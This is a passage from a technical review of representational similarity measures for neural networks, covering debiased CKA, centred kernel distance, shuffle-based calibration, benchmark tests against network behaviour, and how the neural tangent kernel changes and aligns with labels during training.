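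They also run the calculation in reverse to estimate the overlaps in the full population. This requires an assumption about how the eigenvalues fall off, and they assume a power law. The method can recover only the leading components because the sample has lost the others. Debiasing does not need the power-law assumption, but it does not restore these overlaps either.

When the aim is to compare two layers of artificial networks as they are, no units are missing, so debiased CKA is enough. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested Chun's estimator on simulated layers with a shared signal. The estimator's score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. The paper attributes this to the estimator correcting for a dependence between units that the simulation did not contain.

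### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. For a fixed number of independent samples, an estimator's expected value is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible samples, but CKA is not a polynomial because it divides by a square root.

The centred kernel distance (CKD) avoids the division. First divide each kernel matrix by the layer's number of units. Then

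CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Leaving out repeated inputs and, in the first two terms, repeated units gives an unbiased estimate of each term. The sum of these estimates is also unbiased, but its square root, the estimate of CKD, is biased.

Xiong and colleagues also limit how much the estimate can vary between samples. For M inputs and N₁ and N₂ units, let ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. The variance of the estimated CKD² is at most

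C(CKD² ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. The estimate is more precise when the two representations are nearly the same, because the first term then almost disappears.

The rate at which this bound shrinks does not depend on the input dimension. This is unusual because learning how a single unit responds across a space of images generally takes exponentially more samples as the dimension rises. The dimension can still affect C, unless the responses have a fixed range. In a test with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the error shrank similarly for images from ImageNet and images from a different collection.

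With 100 units from each system and 1,000 inputs, ε is 0.021. Using 100,000 inputs instead lowers it only to 0.020, whereas recording 1,000 units from each system lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal. They suggest estimating the error by resampling inputs and units together, except when the distance is close to zero, where this method is unreliable.

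CKD's drawback is that it depends on scale. If a second network's activations are twice the first's, CKA is 1, but CKD² is nine times the first network's HSIC with itself. The estimate of CKD² can also be negative for very similar networks. With several networks, adjusting the whole table of distances can fix this, but it adds a small bias.

### Shuffling the pairing

The corrections so far apply only to CKA and closely related measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes null calibration, which works for any measure because it finds the chance level by experiment. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the steps are:

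1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of the inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in the first network is paired with a random input in the second, and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort s and the shuffled scores into one list and read off the critical value τ. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

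Identical representations keep a score of 1. If the networks are unrelated, the true pairing is equivalent to another random pairing, so the chance that s exceeds τ is at most 5%. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores, including s itself, that are at least as high as s.

Networks A and B from the running example have a linear CKA of 0.85. With three inputs there are only six pairings. Two of them, including the true one, give 0.85, two give 0.80 and two give 0.39. A wrong pairing scores as high as the true one, so the calibrated score is zero. A and B may really be similar, but three inputs are too few to show it.

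For CKA, one can also calculate the average over all shuffles directly as √(R_K R_L)/(n − 1), where R_K and R_L are now the participation ratios of the two centred Gram matrices. For A and B, these ratios are 1.60 and 1.16, which gives 0.68, the same as the average of the six scores.

In the simulations, calibration brought the scores of unrelated data to zero for every measure tested, and its results agreed closely with debiased CKA. Subtracting the average shuffled score worked as well, but expressing the score in standard deviations caused problems when the shuffled scores were skewed. The method takes little extra compute for CKA, since shuffling the inputs only reorders a matrix already computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. When the researchers used the method to re-examine claims that large networks converge, it weakened the evidence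 from CKA but not from neighbour scores.

### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks with 12 and 24 layers, that means choosing from 288 scores. Even if the networks are unrelated, some of these scores will be high by chance. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which weakens the effect, but deeper networks still have an advantage because they have more pairs. When layers differ in width, the search also favours the widest ones, because ordinary CKA gives them the highest chance scores.

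Calibrating each pair separately does not solve this problem. At the 5% level, about 14 of 288 unrelated pairs would still exceed their own critical values, and the search would pick the highest-scoring one.

The shuffle test has to repeat the whole search. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of the second network, recomputes all 288 scores and keeps the highest. The critical value comes from these maxima. Using one reordering for all layers preserves the similarities between neighbouring layers, so the test does not treat the 288 scores as independent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this on simulated networks with 2 to 128 unrelated layers. The highest raw score and the highest separately calibrated score both rose with depth, while the score calibrated on the whole search stayed the same. If a researcher tries several values of k or σ and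 reports the best result, each shuffle has to repeat that search too.

### What shuffling leaves in place

Xiong and colleagues object that null calibration, which they describe as finding a zero point by resampling, does not correct the bias from sampling only some inputs or units. The objection is clearest for missing units. In the earlier example, two samples of 200 units from one representation had a debiased CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. Shuffling would put the chance level near zero, so calibration could not raise the score to 1.

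The objection is right when inputs are limited and the layers differ in dimension. Suppose two layers have participation ratios of 250 and 4,000 and a true CKA of 0.5. On 1,000 inputs, ordinary CKA is about 0.60 and the average shuffled score is 0.40. Rescaling from that average gives (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.33, and rescaling from the higher critical value gives even less. Debiased CKA would be close to 0.5. If the participation ratios were equal, rescaling from the average would recover the true value, which may be why calibration and debiasing agreed in the simulations.

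Shuffling is therefore a sound test of whether two representations are related at all, and Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation test for whether CKD is zero. A calibrated score is less reliable as a measure of how similar the representations are.

### What the probe inputs contribute

Calibrating by shuffling also doesn't remove the similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will have similar representations in almost any network, even an untrained one. For instance, two infinitely wide random networks of the same design have a CKA of 1 before training. Calibration would not reduce this score, because shuffling one network destroys the inherited match too, so the shuffled baseline doesn't include it.

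*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested calibrated CKA by passing the same random Gaussian vectors through pairs of unrelated random networks, and the score stayed at zero. This result may not carry over to photographs and sentences, which have many similarities for the networks to preserve. Independent Gaussian vectors have few, because in high dimensions they are all about equally unlike one another.

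The paper also cites a 2022 remedy by Cui and colleagues, which uses regression to remove the effect of the inputs. In the running example, networks B and C have a CKA of 0.35. If we subtract from each centred similarity matrix the best-fitting multiple of the inputs' own matrix, the cosine between the remainders is −1.00, so the positive score came entirely from the structure of the inputs. The remainders are opposite because B moves (1,1) towards (0,1), whereas C moves it towards (1,0).

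This correction can remove too much. If a task requires a network to preserve the similarities among its inputs, preserving them is part of what the network has learned. The result also depends on how one measures similarity between inputs, and comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure it for photographs. Reporting the inherited similarity next to the score is simpler. Laakso and Cottrell did this by showing that their networks resembled one another far more than they resembled the raw input, and Kornblith and colleagues did it by including untrained networks.

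Groups of inputs cause a related problem. If half the probe inputs are cats and half are trucks, any two networks that separate cats from trucks will score higher than they do under shuffling, even if they agree on nothing else. Frames from the same video or sentences from the same document have a similar effect. For grouped inputs, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. For example, shuffling cats only with cats and trucks only with trucks tests whether the networks also agree within each class.

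A few inputs can also determine the score, as Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 for very large networks. Suppose two layers with ten effective dimensions are unrelated for 995 of 1,000 inputs. In both layers, the other five inputs lie close together, 15 times as far from the centre as a typical input and in a direction the rest do not use. CKA is then about 0.9, debiased or not, but about 0.01 without those five inputs. Calibrating against shuffled inputs would not help, because almost no shuffle matches the five with one another. Recomputing the score without the inputs that contribute most would reveal the problem. An outlier in only one of the networks lowers the score instead, as in Davari's manipulations.

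Very regular sets of stimuli can exaggerate small differences. In the circle example by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, the linear CKA between two equally good four-unit codes is 0.82 with four evenly spaced stimuli, 0.89 with eight, and 0.94 with stimuli all around the circle. The remaining difference from 1 comes from having only four units. With eight evenly spaced units and stimuli all around the circle, no rotation of the code would lower CKA below 0.999. An experimenter who tests only four stimuli could therefore mistake a harmless rotation for a difference between two animals, or for a change in one animal over time.

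### What to report with a score

A CKA of 0.6 could come from two unrelated layers or from two very similar ones. To tell which, a reader needs to know:

- the measure and its settings, such as k or σ, and whether the researchers used a debiased estimator;
- the number of inputs, where they came from and whether they form groups;
- the width and participation ratio of each layer and, for recordings, how many units are missing;
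- the average and critical value of the shuffled scores, and how many layer pairs and settings the researchers tried before choosing one;
- the scores for untrained copies of the networks and for the raw inputs;
- how much the score changes with a new sample of inputs, with a new training run, and without the few most influential inputs.

If the conclusion depends on the choice of measure, the report should include the conflicting scores. Xiong and colleagues also advise using several measures together, although they had just proposed a way to estimate one distance.

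## Do the scores track differences in behaviour?

A similarity score can be statistically sound and still be unrelated to how the networks behave. To check, researchers compute scores for networks whose behaviour they know and see whether pairs that behave differently get lower scores.

Klabunde and colleagues do not expect representational and functional measures to correlate in general. They point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference, as it did for networks D and E. But representations can also differ when the outputs are the same.

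### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran the first systematic test, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They required a similarity measure to be sensitive, meaning that it responds to changes that affect how a network functions, and specific, meaning that it ignores changes that don't.

The first two trials were informal and used BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers. The specificity trial compared copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) placed the seventh layers of two copies farther apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

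To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear readout to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. The readout was 80% accurate with all components present. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between copies with different seeds.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy at that point |
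|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed the loss of more than half of what the readout had learned. The formulas explain why. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the original Gram matrix, deleting components changes the two scores to

CKA = √(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ λ_i²) and Procrustes cosine = √(Σ_kept λ_i / Σ λ_i)

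Suppose one component holds half the variance and 50 others hold 1% each. Deleting all 50 lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.71 but CKA only to 0.99.

### Rank correlations with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned the trials into benchmarks. They collected representations that differed in seed, depth or number of components, and took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For every other representation they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and then the rank correlation between the two. The table gives Spearman correlations:

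| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
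| ResNet-14: seed and layer | House numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no vision results because the layers had more units than there were images. No measure was best throughout, but Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes because it was usually close to the best.

The high correlations in the first row are weaker evidence than they appear. Accuracy changed a lot with depth and only a little with the seed, so any measure that grows with the number of layers between two representations would also correlate highly with differences in accuracy.

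The misleading sentence pairs are a harder test. They check whether a model relies on shared words to decide that one sentence implies another. For instance, "the lawyer paid the judge" doesn't imply "the judge paid the lawyer". A hundred copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between their representations correlated with these differences in accuracy, even though the researchers computed the representations from ordinary sentences alone. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.19 for CKA.

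Given this result, some of PWCCA's strong response to the random seed in the first specificity trial evidently reflected real differences in behaviour. That response is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in PWCCA than it first appeared.

Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which makes the size of these correlations easier to judge. If a measure tracks behaviour, then of two representations, the one farther from the reference should have the larger accuracy gap. Ignoring ties, this holds in a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. The figure is 84% for CKA in the first row and 71% for PWCCA on the misleading pairs. For Procrustes, it is 59% on antonyms and 52% on corrupted images.

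### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures process images, three process language and four process graphs, such as networks of citations between papers. All the tests use only the last hidden layer, except one on layer order.

Two of its six tests use differences in the networks' predictions as the ground truth. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They correlated the similarity scores with the pairs' differences in accuracy and, separately, with differences in their outputs on individual inputs. They measured the output differences in two ways: by the share of inputs on which two networks chose different classes, and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full class probabilities.

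In the other four tests, the ground truth came from the experimental design. For three of them, the researchers trained groups of five networks, each group under a different condition, and a measure passed if it scored networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input predicted the label, or how strongly the training data had been altered. The fourth test required layers of one network to be less similar the further apart they were.

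The table shows Spearman correlations for the two prediction tests, with one network from each domain: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for language and ResNet-18 for images. Output differences are Jensen–Shannon divergences. A positive number means that networks with higher similarity scores behaved more alike.

| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: vision | Outputs: graph | Outputs: language | Outputs: vision |
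|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard (neighbours) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| GULP | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |

Results were much clearer on some of the tests by design. For the three tests with groups, *ReSi* reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. With two groups of five, random scores give about 0.44. CKA reached 1.00 on ResNet-18 for both random labels and artificial clues. On BERT it reached only 0.59 and 0.38 respectively, and no measure exceeded 0.64 for artificial clues. PWCCA ordered the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly, but its correlation with layer distance in ResNet-18 was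 only 0.11.

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision, and neighbour measures as a group did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain but first in none.

How the representations are prepared can matter as much as which measure is used. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which first scales each representation to the same overall size. On GraphSAGE, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. On BERT, however, the unscaled version was much better at separating networks by the share of random labels in their training data (0.86 against 0.49), so the size of a representation sometimes reflects how the network was trained.

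### Trained networks, untrained networks and families

The scores correlate more strongly with differences in behaviour when the networks differ more. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), Bo, Soni and colleagues compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained copies. On each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and compared the readouts' predictions and errors.

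The first test was how well each measure separates groups of networks, using d′, the gap between average scores in units of their spread. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks best, with an average d′ of 3.73. CCA scored only 0.57, and linear predictivity, which predicts one network's activations from the other's by ridge regression, only 0.55. The soft matching distance, which pairs individual units, separated architectures best, at 1.61.

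The behavioural measures also separated trained from untrained networks, with an average d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 when separating architectures. Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers interested in function should prefer measures that respond to training. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead treats separating architectures and training methods as a natural benchmark. That benchmark is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a network was built and trained, but a measure can do well on it by responding to differences that hardly affect behaviour.

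Bo and colleagues then correlated the full tables of representational and behavioural similarity:

| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The untrained networks may account for much of this. Suppose 4 of the 19 networks are untrained, leaving 105 pairs of trained networks and 66 other pairs. If the trained pairs score three standard deviations higher than the others on both kinds of similarity, the correlation is about 0.68, even if the two similarities are unrelated within each group. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones, such as different starting weights. In *ReSi*, where only the seed varies, the same measures do much worse.

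Linear predictivity did poorly because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues found that a trained network's activations can predict an untrained network's activations well. This is a serious weakness for neuroscientists who use such predictions to argue that a model and a brain area do the same job.

### Comparing whole networks

A network's behaviour depends on all its layers, so comparing only one layer may miss the cause of a difference in behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages CKA over every pair of layers. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, instead merge several layers' similarity matrices into one matrix per network before comparing the networks.

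They start by converting a centred similarity matrix C into a table of probabilities:

P = (1/n)11ᵀ + αC

where α is a positive number small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of C sums to zero, so each row of P sums to one, and P describes a random walk between probe inputs. In network A, a walk at (1,0) stays there with probability 0.67, moves to (1,1) with probability 0.27 and moves to (0,1) with probability 0.07. CKA gives the same score for these tables as for the original matrices, because centring removes the constant and normalisation removes α.

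Alternating diffusion merges layers by multiplying their tables together. For two layers, the product gives the probability of getting from one input to another in two steps, one using each layer's similarities. Multiplying C by the constant part of another table gives zero, so centring the merged table leaves only the product of the layers' centred matrices, up to a constant. A distinction between inputs therefore has a large effect on the merged table only if it is prominent in all the chosen layers. AD-CKA applies the CKA formula to the merged tables, and AD-DistCorr instead applies distance correlation, which starts from distances rather than dot products.

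The table compares them with the earlier measures in *ReSi*:

| Test and network | CKA | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr | Best of the 24 earlier measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy, VGG-19 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
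| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

AD-CKA raised the best correlation on the hardest of Ding and colleagues' language tests, from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning.

The gains depend on which layers go into the product. On BERT, Khandaita and Gerken merged five layers spread over the network for accuracy and the last two for outputs. The choices also differed between vision architectures. They say widely spread layers worked best for accuracy in language models, which suggests that they compared choices on the benchmark itself. If so, part of the gain could be luck. With 45 independent pairs and no real relationship, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the best of ten independent choices would average about 0.23. Choosing layers on one set of trained networks and testing them on another would show whether luck contributed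 to the gain.

A simpler variant, multi-scale CKA, multiplies one layer's table by itself, which squares the eigenvalues and gives large components even more weight. For networks A and B, it lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.81. In the benchmark, Khandaita and Gerken averaged the multi-scale score with the ordinary one, and the results changed little. For accuracy on ResNet-18, for example, the result went from 0.36 to 0.38.

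Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, modify the kernel within a single layer. Their measure, MKA, counts only each input's nearest neighbours and gives every row of the similarity matrix the same total, which limits the influence of outliers. In the part of *ReSi* they ran, MKA had the best average rank for vision among the few measures compared, while ordinary CKA was clearly best for language. On graphs, MKA was level with other measures of local similarity. Islam and colleagues also note that a simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours did as well as MKA and often better, so the restriction to neighbours probably matters more than the rest of MKA's design.

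### How much the correlations can support

Many of the correlations in *ReSi* are hard to distinguish from noise. With 45 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level if the pairs are independent, but they are not, because each of the ten networks appears in nine of them. Even if 24 independent measures had no relation to behaviour, the highest of their correlations would average about 0.29. The real measures overlap, which lowers this figure, but on VGG-19 the best earlier measure reached only 0.11 for accuracy. Rankings of measures on a single network therefore mean little, and patterns across many networks are more reliable.

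Correlations may also be low because the networks barely differ in behaviour. Ding and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-14 networks, whose accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. An accuracy near 90% measured on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. The differences between the networks could therefore be mostly chance, which no similarity measure could predict.

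Accuracy is a poor stand-in for what a network has learned, even when it is measured precisely. Two networks with 90% accuracy can make their mistakes on entirely different images, in which case their accuracy difference is zero even though they disagree on 20% of the images. Comparing individual outputs avoids this problem, and in *ReSi*, CKA correlated better with output differences than with accuracy differences on BERT and GraphSAGE. But networks can agree on ordinary inputs while using different methods, as the copies of BERT showed on the misleading sentence pairs.

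Readouts also don't show whether the network itself uses the information they find. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* therefore disables groups of units and measures the effect on the network's own performance. This test could detect cases like network G, where a large component has no influence on the output.

The results support using similarity matrices to make claims about large differences, such as whether a network has been trained, and some claims about how it was trained. They don't justify inferring from a slightly lower CKA that two training runs will produce networks that behave differently. Very high scores are more informative. In experiments with three classes of maps, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that the probability of high functional similarity approached 1 as representational similarity approached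 1. High functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low.

Allowing more flexible maps has mixed effects. CCA and linear predictivity track differences in behaviour poorly across very different networks, but PWCCA was the best of the three measures at detecting deleted components and differences between fine-tuning seeds. The largest components dominate PWCCA less than they dominate CKA, which helps when smaller components affect behaviour but can add noise when they don't.

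The readout view averages over possible labels, whereas *ReSi* uses one particular set of labels per dataset. GULP predicted differences between readouts well when Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave them random labels, but in *ReSi*'s tests on BERT, networks that GULP rated as more alike tended to have less similar outputs. A comparison restricted to the relevant labels might do better. *ReSi* does not test the tangent kernel, so there is no comparable evidence on whether networks with similar tangent kernels behave alike.

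## Does the tangent kernel stay fixed, and what does its movement show?

One can predict a trained network from its starting tangent kernel only if the kernel stays nearly the same during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in infinitely wide networks. Researchers call training lazy when the kernel barely changes, and call it rich training or feature learning when the kernel and the hidden representations change substantially.

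If training is lazy, two networks with the same starting kernel respond in the same way to the same errors throughout training, so comparing them before training is enough. If the networks learn features, a comparison at the start can miss most of what they will learn. In that case, the changes in each network's kernel may show what it has learned from its labels.

### Output scale, width and parametrisation

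Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes its training lazy. Tiny changes in the weights can then fit the targets, so the gradients stay close to their starting values. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* divides the output by γ, the inverse of this constant. It first subtracts the network's initial output, which a small γ would otherwise magnify.

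The study illustrates the effect of γ with a chain of L weights that all start at 1, a single input of 1 and a target of 1. The weights stay equal to one another during training, so the output is (w^L − 1)/γ, and fitting the target moves w from 1 to (1 + γ)^(1/L). The tangent kernel of this chain is Lw^(2L−2)/γ². With two weights, training multiplies the kernel by 1 + γ, so it grows by 1% when γ is 0.01 and becomes 101 times as large when γ is 100, although the network fits the target in both cases.

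Width has a similar effect in the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used. Suppose the last layer has N inputs and the output is α/√N times their weighted sum. The kernel scales as α², so the learning rate has to scale as 1/α² to keep the output changing at a normal speed. The hidden units then move in proportion to 1/(α√N). If α is 1, this movement goes to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. Setting α to 1/(γ√N) cancels the width, so the hidden units move in proportion to γ.

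An infinitely wide network can therefore still learn features if one divides the last layer's sum by N instead of √N and raises the learning rate to match. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this approach to deep networks of any design in 2021 and called it the maximal update parametrisation. Whether a wide network is lazy thus depends on its scaling, which γ controls in this parametrisation.

*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with new images at every training step. Below a γ of about 0.001 to 0.01, the networks were essentially at the lazy limit, and reducing γ further did not change their loss curves. At large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping, sometimes in several steps. Given enough training, networks with a γ above 1 were usually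 at least as accurate as those with a γ of 1, but the gains levelled off. Earlier studies that trained repeatedly on the same images had found that very strong feature learning lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on how much data is available.

The researchers also compared the outputs of pairs of networks on test images. Two lazy networks computed nearly the same function, and so did two rich networks by the end of training, but a lazy network's outputs did not closely match a rich network's.

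### The evidence against a fixed kernel

According to Shan and Bordelon, Stanislav Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the kernel changes during an initial phase, after which one can treat it as roughly static. Canatar and Pehlevan add in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that a linear approximation taken later in training describes the final network well. If so, a fixed kernel can be a reasonable model of late training, but the starting kernel is the wrong one to use.

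Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and repeated this from five random starts. They then calculated how the loss would have fallen if the tangent kernel had stayed at its initial value, and found that the real network learned significantly faster.

The kernel's growth could be part of the explanation, since a larger kernel speeds up learning in every direction. To check this, they scaled up the initial kernel to the size of the final one and used it from the first step. This favoured the fixed kernel, because the real network's kernel reached that size only during training. The network still learned faster, so its kernel must have changed in shape as well as size. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose during training and then levelled off.

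A further experiment varied only γ in a wide ResNet trained on 100 images. With γ at 1, the network was wide enough that its features hardly changed. With a larger γ, the loss at first fell as it had with γ at 1, then fell faster once the kernel began to align with the labels.

These experiments show that the initial kernel mispredicts the speed of training. We can conclude less from them about predictions on new inputs, because Shan and Bordelon studied the kernel only on the training set. Lou and colleagues cite studies in which infinite-width kernels nearly matched ordinary networks across a range of designs and datasets, though convolutional networks that learned features did better than the kernels. A fixed kernel can therefore come close to a network's accuracy even if the network learns in a different way.

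### Why the kernel turns towards the labels

A two-layer linear network is enough to show the mechanism. It computes f(x) = v · Wx, where W contains the hidden weights and v the output weights. Let g = Σ (y_i − f(x_i))x_i, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its remaining error. Under gradient flow the weights change as

dW/dt = vgᵀ and dv/dt = Wg

The matrices WWᵀ and vvᵀ then change at the same rate, Wgvᵀ + vgᵀWᵀ, so their difference stays constant. If all weights start near zero, this difference is near zero, and WWᵀ stays close to vvᵀ. Since vvᵀ has rank one, W must be close to rank one as well, so all hidden units respond to the same direction r in the input, with different strengths.

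If u is the length of v and r has length 1, the output is u²(r · x) and the tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = u²[(r · x)(r · x′) + x · x′]

The term (r · x)(r · x′) comes from the output weights and is, up to scale, the Gram matrix of the hidden layer. The term x · x′ comes from the hidden weights and is the similarity of the raw inputs. Once the network fits the targets, r · x_i is proportional to y_i, so the hidden layer's Gram matrix is a multiple of the label matrix yyᵀ, and this change in the hidden representation moves the tangent kernel towards the labels.

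In the running example with the target x₁ + x₂, this process leads to network F from the discussion of the sceptics, up to a rotation of its hidden layer. Network A computes the same sum, but its tangent kernel is three times the Gram matrix of the inputs. A wide network with small random weights starts with a kernel of nearly the same shape as A's. The centred alignment with the targets is 0.32 for A's kernel and 0.55 for F's. The CKA between the two kernels is 0.96, so using it to compare the kernel before and after training would barely reveal the change.

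Shan and Bordelon extend the argument to deeper linear networks. With H hidden layers, the term (r · x)(r · x′) is H times as large relative to x · x′. In the example, the final alignment would be 0.80 with three hidden layers and 0.96 with nine. It never reaches 1, because the first layer's weights always contribute the raw inputs' similarities. In experiments with ReLU networks on handwritten digits, deeper networks also ended up more aligned.

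They use a separate model to explain why this alignment speeds up training. The model has no network, and its kernel's features change in the direction that most reduces the loss at the next step. If Δ is the vector of errors and c sets how fast the features can change, then K + cΔΔᵀ stays constant. If the outputs start at zero, the errors shrink from −y to zero, so the kernel goes from K₀ to K₀ + cyyᵀ. Gradient descent on a real network doesn't follow this rule for changing the kernel, but the linear network arrives at a kernel of the same form.

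Shan and Bordelon analyzed a two-layer ReLU network with one output and random labels. Their approximate derivation shows that, early in training, the output weights' part of the kernel grows much faster along the labels than in an average direction, by a factor proportional to the number of training inputs. The hidden weights' part grows equally in all directions. Simulations matched these results, although the derivation assumes that no unit switches between active and inactive on any input.

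The hidden weights' part of the kernel matters more when a network has several outputs. Shan and Bordelon found that each output's block of the kernel aligns most with the labels of its own class, which they call kernel specialisation. In a network trained to separate ten Gaussian clusters, the hidden weights' part of a block grew about twice as fast towards its own class as towards the others. A linear network cannot specialise this way, because specialisation depends on different inputs activating different units.

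### Tracking the change with CKA

Baratin and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel while training a larger network, the convolutional VGG19, on CIFAR-10. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the kernel's largest and average eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold.

The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones. Baratin and colleagues summarise this with the effective rank, which they calculate by dividing each eigenvalue by the total, taking the entropy of these shares and raising e to that power. The effective rank equals the number of eigenvalues if all are the same size and approaches 1 if one dominates. It fell to less than a tenth of its initial value early in training. The top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for over 70% of the total. Over the same period, the CKA between the kernel and the labels rose.

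The leading eigenvectors can show which features the kernel has picked up. In a small demonstration, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network to decide whether points in a square lay inside a central disc, then plotted the tangent kernel's eigenvectors as functions over the square. After some training, circular patterns matching the disc's boundary appeared among the leading eigenvectors, so the task could be seen in the kernel without looking at the network's outputs.

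They also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. With many random labels, the CKA between the kernel and the correct labels of test images rose much higher than the CKA with the partly random labels of training images. This would be expected if the kernel follows the true classes. For example, in a balanced two-class problem where half the labels are random, a kernel that matched the true classes perfectly would have an alignment of 1 with the correct labels and about 0.25 with the noisy ones.

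The kernel also changed when the network began to memorise the random labels. The alignment of individual layers tended to peak at about the same time as test accuracy, and the effective rank on the training images began to rise again as test accuracy fell. In this experiment, one could have detected overfitting from the kernel on the training images alone.

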